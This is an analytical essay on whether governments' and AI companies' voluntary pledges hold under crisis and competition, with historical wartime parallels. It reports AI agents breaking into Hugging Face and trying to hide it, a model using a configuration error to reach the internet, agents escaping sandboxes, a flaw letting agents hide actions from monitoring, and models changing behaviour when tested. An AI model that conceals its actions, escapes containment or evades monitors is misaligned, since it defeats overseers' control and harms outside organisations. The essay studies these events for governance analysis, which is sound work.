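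Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views. The government said it was choosing its suppliers and protecting military operations. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided how much control a person must have over a weapon.

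The department broke no international pledge in this dispute. Anthropic was asking for more than the United States had promised other governments, since the Political Declaration permits autonomous weapons and American policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department may have refused because it wanted to keep the option of removing the human, or because it objected on principle to a supplier's veto over a policy it meant to keep. Its stated position fits the second explanation. But a government that never intended to use a weapon in a certain way would have given up little by agreeing to the restriction, unless it expected circumstances to change. Officials argued that circumstances could change, citing emergencies.

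### What the pledges could still do in a crisis

War on the Rocks makes the best case for modest agreements of this kind, which it treats as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They will not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power, but they might stop an accident from turning into a war that neither side wants. The Soviet–American hotline of 1963 carried messages during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016 President Obama used the same channel to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

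At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In the vaguer Chinese account, quoted in War on the Rocks, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should keep the technology under human control.

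Reportable incidents had already occurred. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an exercise and tried to hide what they had done, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If such an agent had entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them. A believable message from Washington could change their decision. In the worked example, lowering the suspected chance of a breach from 20% to 5% would be enough for the government to keep complying.

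Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would need technical staff to run the channel. He thought it could stay useful in a period of tension if both sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

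Such arrangements have a mixed record at best. China broke off its military talks with the United States during the Taiwan crisis of 2022. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement, in 2023, after invading Ukraine. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and changed the subject to export controls on chips. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

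A channel also helps only with accidents. It would not stop a commander from deliberately switching off the approval step because the enemy's drones are faster. Liao warned of a more gradual change, in which officers under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's advice unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. British bombing policy widened in much the same way after May 1940.

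A pledge to keep humans in control is most likely to hold for nuclear weapons, since no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. But in a crisis, a government that fears losing its leaders to a surprise attack might be tempted to make retaliation automatic. The Soviet Union built a system for that situation, known as Perimeter, in the 1980s. Decades before any such pledge existed, Soviet planners left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

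An incident channel could even give an attacker an excuse. A government that had struck deliberately could say that its AI had malfunctioned, and the victim could not inspect the system to check the claim. Rivals have more reason to believe such a message if they have already used the channel for smaller accidents and the explanations turned out to be true, so how they use the channel in the months before a crisis may matter more than having one.

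## AI companies' safety pledges under competition

The companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangers, protect them from theft and, in some cases, stop work if the risk becomes too great. No war has tested these promises. A company is more tempted to break them when a rival pulls ahead, or when a large contract or funding round depends on having the best model. A serious safety incident is also a crisis, but it may make a company more cautious.

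### How companies differ from governments

Breaking a promise should be riskier for a company than for a state. A government that breaks a political promise rarely has to defend itself in court, but a company can be sued by customers, investors and regulators who believe it misled them. Its customers can also switch to a competitor, and its employees can resign and describe what they saw.

Under the same pressures, a company can also lose customers for keeping its pledges. Customers who want the most capable model will favor whoever releases it first, and the Defense Department moved to drop Anthropic because the company would not give up its restrictions on military use.

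Companies also have less freedom than governments to hold back together. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a good purpose may not excuse them. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Competitors may still write many kinds of safety standards together, so a joint pause in AI training would not necessarily be illegal, but companies' lawyers have reason to worry that it might be. A company that pledges alone avoids this legal problem but has no assurance that its rivals will also hold back.

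### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

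Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements and settled the rest with their co-authors.

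OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the average cannot exceed 20.8% with those scores, so 17% is probably correct. The next weakest area was third-party reporting, which meant offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

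These scores measure public disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise in private. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produced either. Every company satisfied the indicator on reporting what its models could do, but such reports also advertise the models.

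The study also covers ordinary times. None of the indicators required a company to withhold a model it could have profitably released, so the scores are poor evidence of what a company would do if it fell behind. The original pledges covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, which exempted companies that were behind. In September 2023 the administration changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

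The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents that second round as a complement to a British summit on AI safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy" a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Keeping this promise could make a company fall behind its competitors, so it is a better test of whether pledges hold under competition than the commitments of 2023. However, each company sets its own threshold and may later change it.

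An early dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned disclosure. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, and published a first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise to be open about its safety testing. Google told Time that it was honouring its commitments, and it had labelled the first release "experimental". A company that treats an experimental release as different from a full one can launch on time and still claim to follow the rule.

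### Making restraint depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic made one of the strictest promises in the industry. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It replaced this rule on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but no longer promised to stop if it lacked one.

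Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap for its safety work. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods for controlling risk were not keeping up. He also worried that the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm if there were no fixed thresholds.

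OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

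Both companies were trying to avoid being the only one to comply. In the worked example, a government that expects its rival to break the rule may do better to break it first, however much it values the future. An AI company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can go further and conclude that losing its place at the frontier would be bad for everyone. It may sincerely believe this, but it can then justify dropping almost any safeguard that slows it down.

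A stricter pledge might not have restrained Anthropic more. If nobody expected the company to stop while others overtook it, the old promise gave false reassurance, and a weaker rule that the company would keep under competition might do more good. The firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model preserve their understanding in a similar way, by asking less of one another in a boom. But those firms loosen the rule together, while Anthropic and OpenAI each loosened their own pledges separately.

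Outsiders could also check OpenAI's condition more easily than Anthropic's. A rival's release is public, and OpenAI would have to announce its response, whereas Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would oblige none of them to stop.

Anthropic formally withdrew its pause rule before it had to choose in public between keeping and breaking it. The company had not announced that any model had reached the point at which the old policy would have forced a pause. It refused the Defense Department's demands in the same week, so it seems to have been more willing to lose a customer than to fall behind its rivals.

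Both companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company without a lead over its competitors. They could reconcile their policies with that text by arguing that a risk is tolerable if a competitor would create it anyway. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that reading, but they let the companies define intolerable risk.

### The pauses of 2026

The two companies paused some of their work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, while their rivals continued. They made the first pauses mainly because agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

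| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days |
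| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the August pauses themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests.

The September pause is the best documented. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses had let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet".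 Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

These episodes weaken the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. They do not refute Anthropic's reasoning in February, because each company paused only for days or weeks to repair particular faults. Nobody has yet seen a leading company stop for as long as it takes to develop new safety methods, perhaps while a rival takes its customers, as Anthropic's old pledge could have required.

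Self-interest explains much of what the companies did. An agent that escapes its test environment can damage its developer's systems, and businesses will hesitate to buy one that ignores instructions. Unlike Khrushchev when he ended the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961, a company that sells software to banks and hospitals does not want to look dangerous.

Fear of lawsuits probably also mattered. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have had a claim against it. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers must have known one was possible.

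The companies may also have hoped to forestall regulation by showing that they could control themselves. OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation less well, because it had proposed national rules in June, before the break-in. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it called for "democratic processes" to settle important choices about AI, and counted companies' voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks. A company that expects its promises to become the basis of a law has a reason to keep them, and to make only promises it can accept.

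The best evidence that a norm also played a part comes from early August. Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model at that level. Its own rule therefore required it to act on the finding, and it did roughly what the rule prescribed. But less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so it might have tightened its controls even without the framework. Internal messages could show which reason its managers gave at the time, and some may come out in court if the California case goes far enough.

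### The outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, responded with the same pledge. Both companies' policies on rivals had led people to expect the opposite.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can have METR redact information in a few predefined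 categories.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic's own criteria for independence require that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

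OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. They would see some of its unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needed.

Critics soon compared this with what Altman had promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it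 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The terms for Apollo Research show how the limits work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo described a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal publicly, which at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

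Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI justified the programme by citing its obligations under a White House accord signed later in September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He thought the programme plausibly satisfied the accord. If so, the accord let OpenAI describe a retreat from Altman's stronger pledge as compliance. However, OpenAI calls the programme a first phase and could still meet Altman's commitment.

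Competition gives a company some reason to be cautious about granting evaluators access, because an evaluator who reads its internal messages will learn trade secrets, and METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet limited access has already proved useful. On 22 October METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

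Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary company commitments the weakest in design. He points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, a problem that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve. Rost made the ratings alone and offers his conclusions as hypotheses.

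### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of the board oversees the rest.

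The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" these layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. The committee's own agreements with companies must be verifiable and enforceable by law. The writer notes that the companies used the firmer "will" only when they agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards.

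The accord's wording is a little stronger than this criticism suggests. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying, near the end, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company that never hired an outside evaluator would plainly be breaking its word. But the accord sets no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it.

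None of the four layers obliges a company to delay a model or stop training one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This promise should be much easier for the companies to keep under competition than the Seoul commitment, because paying auditors costs little compared with losing a lead. Compliance will therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave if safety required them to fall behind.

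The accord has since become more precise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and that the White House announced dates for several of the steps. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. Outsiders can check most of these steps, but they have no agreed way of judging whether an auditor is good.

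### When a broken pledge becomes deception

A company can get into legal trouble over a non-binding pledge if the pledge misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, it has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them.

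The commission has used this power against a company that broke a voluntary promise in a crisis. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told customers it would never share their personal information. It closed in May 2000 and offered its customer list for sale to help pay its debts. The commission sued for deception that July. Toysmart's majority owner, a subsidiary of Disney, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Reputation alone would hardly have stopped the sale, because Toysmart had no future business to protect.

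An AI company would run a similar risk if it advertised a safety test it had secretly skipped. The risk would be much smaller if it changed its policy openly, as Anthropic did, because customers would know of the change before they next chose a model. Deception law therefore works mainly against quiet breaches and does little to prevent formal withdrawals, which have so far been the more important way for AI companies to loosen their pledges.

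The White House accord would be difficult to enforce in this way. Its statement of what companies believe they should do is close to an opinion, though the sentence declaring them "committed" is firmer. The December dates are more definite, but the White House announced them, and a case would be easier to bring if a company had repeated them to its own customers. The commission would also have to show that customers cared. A bank buying an AI agent may well ask who has audited it, but a student using a chatbot probably does not.

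Even a successful case may cost a company little at first, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. The threat of enforcement also depends on officials' willingness to use the law. The FTC was investigating the leading AI companies when the accord was signed, but it has not announced that it regards broken safety pledges as deception.

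California law is more specific. Since January 2026 the largest AI developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so this law also lets developers withdraw commitments. Liability of either kind gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which may help explain the wording of the accord.

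### Rivalry and shared danger

Early in 2026, fear of falling behind led Anthropic to weaken its pledge. That summer, after models had broken into other organisations' systems, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped valuable work. The worked example is consistent with both responses, because crises can change the temptation to break a rule in different ways. A crisis of rivalry raises the prize for being the only one to break it, as the war in that example did when it increased the prize from 5 to 15.

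Suppose the prize is again 5, two companies have each promised to train models only under strict controls, and breaking the promise brings a 40% chance of an accident that costs the company responsible 10. The expected cost of breaking it is then 4. A company that breaks its promise alone now earns only 1, less than the 3 each earns when both comply. If both break their promises, each ends up with –3, so a company that expects its rival to do so still does better to comply and earn 0. Both would therefore comply even without a promise. By Lipson's distinction, this would be regular behaviour without cooperation, and the norm would not explain it.

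This works only if the company that causes the accident bears the harm. If it bears a tenth and outsiders bear the rest, its expected cost falls to 0.4, while the temptation is still 1.6. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a different company, and without lawsuits or lost customers, OpenAI might have counted little of that harm as its own. Courts can make the responsible company bear some of the cost. California's suit may therefore do more than the accord to make OpenAI cautious, even if the court never considers a voluntary pledge.

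A company may also keep going despite a shared danger if it expects its rivals to cause the accident anyway. Stopping alone would then give up the potential gains without removing much of the risk, which is close to what Anthropic argued in February. The summer's pauses were easier because the faults were in the companies' own systems, so each company could reduce the danger by itself.

Companies may not weigh these costs as deliberately as the example assumes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations drift away from their safety rules without deciding to break them. It draws on three disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch,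 the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies, which define their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results. They acknowledge that because all their historical cases ended in disaster, the cases show how such drift happens but not how often it ends badly. The mechanism is still a reason to doubt that the caution of 2026 will last. The Hugging Face attack made the danger vivid to people who had treated it as hypothetical. If a year passes without another serious incident, managers may take that as evidence that their models are safe, and engineers who ask for a pause may find it harder to get one.

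## Whether legal force, verification or escape clauses make a rule hold

The legally binding Soviet–American naval agreement of 1972 has a better record than the non-binding Pacific code of 2014, but a lack of legal force may not be why promises give way in a crisis. The Second World War offers a rough test, because the same governments entered it with treaty rules on submarines and poison gas but only declarations on bombing cities.

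### Submarines, bombers and gas

A 1930 treaty forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting the people on board in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The naval powers reaffirmed the rule in 1936, and Germany accepted it that year. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship, and Hitler at first tightened the limits on his submarines. The navy then persuaded him to lift them one by one, and in August 1940 Germany announced that it would sink any ship in a wide area around Britain. The United States had also accepted the rule, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

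The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. Britain and Germany had both ratified it and held stocks of gas. Germany murdered prisoners in gas chambers, but in almost six years of war neither country used gas against the other's troops or cities.

Legro (1997) compared the restraints on submarines, bombing and gas in *Which norms matter?*. He judged each rule by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. By those measures the submarine rule was at least as strong as the ban on gas, so the strength of the rules cannot explain the outcomes. Legro's explanation was organisational culture, meaning an armed service's dominant beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarines as raiders of merchant shipping and pressed to use them freely, while the British navy thought mainly in terms of battleships. The RAF had built its identity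 on bombing the enemy's homeland. Neither country's army had made gas central to its plans, and German officers who wanted a fast-moving war expected it to slow their own troops.

Culture is hard to separate from circumstances. Britain lived on imports and Germany had far less shipping to lose, so almost any German navy would have wanted to attack trade more than a British one did. The US Navy had also planned around battleships, yet it abandoned the submarine rule on its first day at war.

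Deterrence is the main rival explanation for the restraint on gas. The best evidence for it comes from wars in which the victim could not retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had accepted the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used it in China. War on the Rocks notes that the norm against chemical weapons has often failed over the past century, most recently in Syria, with few international repercussions. But the threat of retaliation with ordinary bombs did not protect British and German cities, and deterrence does not easily explain why leaders in both countries feared retaliation with gas so much more.

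The history of the gas and submarine rules suggests that whether a rule holds depends much more on how much a side would gain by breaking it than on its legal form. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military planners to calculate coldly whether gas would help to win the war, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised that gas would not be decisive, would hamper Allied troops and would invite retaliation, and he reluctantly gave way. Gas offered little gain against soldiers with masks, so the fear of retaliation could outweigh it. By contrast, a submarine that surfaced to warn its target lost the surprise that made it useful, and it had no room for survivors, so obeying the submarine rule put captains at a serious disadvantage in almost every encounter.

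The wording of the gas ban may still have helped. Schelling observed that enemies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas they would have to argue over what "some gas" meant. But the submarine rule was also fairly clear, and it did not hold.

### What the statistics say about ratification

One war is too small a sample to settle what legal force adds. Two statistical studies of twentieth-century wars reach apparently conflicting conclusions.

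Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that treaties matter under certain conditions. According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow's data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War. For each pair of enemies, Morrow coded how well each side complied in nine areas, including bombing, gas, conduct at sea and the treatment of prisoners.

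The overall record is mixed. *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a later draft by Morrow (2009), gives 947 codings that rest mostly on direct evidence. Of these, 41% show full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none. Enemies tended to comply to similar degrees. They were at the same level in 580 of 1,066 observations and at most one level apart in more than 90%.

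A simple comparison shows almost no difference in compliance between states that had ratified the relevant treaty and states that had not. Compliance was even better on bombing, on which no treaty ever entered into force, than on the treatment of prisoners. Morrow's explanation is that a guard can mistreat a prisoner on his own initiative, whereas a soldier can use gas only if his commanders supply it. When individuals can easily break a rule, the enemy cannot tell whether a breach was indiscipline or policy, and may retaliate for one that no government ordered.

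To separate these influences, Morrow used ordinal probit, a method for predicting which of several ranked categories a case falls into. Because each side's conduct affects the other's, he replaced the enemy's observed compliance with an estimate from other variables. He found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. When both enemies had ratified, each responded more strongly to what the other did. A treaty can therefore strengthen restraint while both sides comply and speed up its collapse once one side breaks the rule. This may be why the simple averages look the same.

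Chilton illustrates the argument with German prison camps in the Second World War. About 4% of Germany's prisoners from the western powers died, compared with 57% of its Soviet prisoners. Germany and the western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. However, Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned the eastern campaign as a war of annihilation, so Soviet ratification might well have saved few lives.

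*Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, estimated how many civilians each state deliberately killed in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003. It used regression to relate those deaths to ratification of the Hague or Geneva conventions, military strategy, war aims and other factors. States that had joined the conventions did not kill fewer civilians than states that had not, even among democracies or when both enemies had joined. States killed significantly more when they fought wars of attrition or against guerrillas, when they sought to conquer, and when the war was long. These results held when the two world wars were excluded.

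Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Morrow covered nine areas of conduct, of which the treatment of civilians has the worst record. Valentino and his colleagues looked only at deliberate killing of civilians, so treaties could have improved life in prison camps without affecting their results. They also measured the level of killing, while part of Morrow's finding is about how closely enemies match each other's conduct. The studies still conflict over democracies, because Morrow found that ratification by democracies improved compliance, while Valentino and his colleagues found no such effect on civilian deaths. Their study is probably the better guide to promises of restraint in a crisis, because governments killed civilians when they thought it would force an early surrender, and such promises have to withstand that kind of temptation.

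Later research has looked for the law's effect on states outside the war. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2014 article, argues that a strong enough expectation of coercion by third parties can induce belligerents to spare civilians. Appel and Prorok (2018) found strong support for a related argument, about belligerents' allies and trading partners, in the wars of 1900 to 2003. If they are right, the legal rule works partly by giving outsiders a reason to act, as Blandford suggested.

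### Promising what one would do anyway

Researchers could not assign treaties to states at random in any of these studies. Suppose that 60 of 100 states would treat prisoners well without any treaty, and that 50 of those 60 ratify one. Of the other 40, 10 ratify for show. The treaty changes no state's conduct, yet 83% of its members treat prisoners well, compared with 25% of non-members. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had a large effect.

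Downs, Rocke and Barsoom questioned what high compliance proves because of this problem. They called an agreement deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. Members of a deep agreement usually have more to gain by cheating, so sustaining it requires heavier punishment. Selection can also make the law look weaker than it is, because governments tend to write rules where abuses are worst.

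Chilton reads Morrow's theory as implying that treaties work partly through selection. Ratification can reveal what a government already intends, even without changing what it wants, and so give its enemies a reason to show restraint too. Chilton adds that pressing reluctant governments to ratify would then be a mistake, because ratification would no longer reveal their intentions. A non-binding pledge can reveal intentions in the same way, although a government that expects to break its word can join one more easily.

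Whether a promise is legally binding thus seems to matter less than how tempting it is to break and how others would respond to a breach. Negotiators can change both by adding terms to the agreement, binding or not.

### Verification

Verification mainly raises the later loss in the compliance condition, because it makes others more likely to discover a breach and to discover it sooner. If they discover it quickly enough, verification also reduces the temptation.

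In the crisis of the worked example, a government that breaks the rule alone earns 15 in a year, 12 more than by complying. If its rival discovers the breach after six months and immediately stops complying too, the violator earns 7.5 in the first half of the year and 0.5 in the second. The gain from breaking the rule falls from 12 to 5, which is less than the later loss of 8, so the rule holds. It would also hold if discovery took up to about eight and a half months. This assumes that the gain builds up evenly over the year, as it might in a race to develop a weapon. Verification helps much less if a surprise attack can win everything on the first day.

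Verification would have changed only some of the historical cases. Reliable reports from Rotterdam might have corrected the British belief that Germany had begun a campaign against cities. Faster attribution of cyberattacks would have led to earlier penalties for Russia, if other governments had been willing to impose any. But Khrushchev publicly announced that he would resume nuclear testing, so better monitoring could not have stopped him.

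Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose a state's military weaknesses. Khrushchev's fear of what inspectors would find fits their argument.

Verification works only if someone decides to send the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 member states and an inspection body in The Hague. According to War on the Rocks, that body opened an inspection soon after Britain asked it to examine the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. But it remained passive over Sudan's alleged use of chemical weapons, and admitted Sudan to its executive council.

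### Escape clauses

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how hard their own industries will later press for protection. Under a rigid agreement, a government facing unusually strong pressure breaks the rule and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets that government raise its tariffs for a time, if it accepts a penalty, and then return to the agreement. Governments are also more willing to sign an agreement that has one.

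The cost of using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage routine use and low enough that a government in real trouble prefers it to an open breach. In the worked example, leaving later crises aside, any price between 2 and 8 would do. A government gains only 2 by suspending the rule in a quiet year, so it would not pay more than that. In the crisis it gains 12, and a price below 8 costs it less than the permanent breakdown that follows a breach. If the government pays its partner at least 3, the partner is no worse off than under full compliance. The clause does not reduce the temptation to suspend the rule, but it preserves the later benefits that an open breach would destroy.

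Governments may invoke an escape clause by claiming an emergency they do not have. The United States used the trade rules' safeguard clause to raise its steel tariffs in 2002. Judges at the World Trade Organization found that it had not met the conditions, and it lifted the tariffs in December 2003, when the European Union was ready to retaliate. No comparable judge existed for the promises about bombing, testing or AI. Britain and Germany each decided for themselves when the other's conduct had released them from their promises about bombing. OpenAI's promise to adjust its safeguards only if a rival releases a dangerous system likewise lets OpenAI decide whether that condition has been met.

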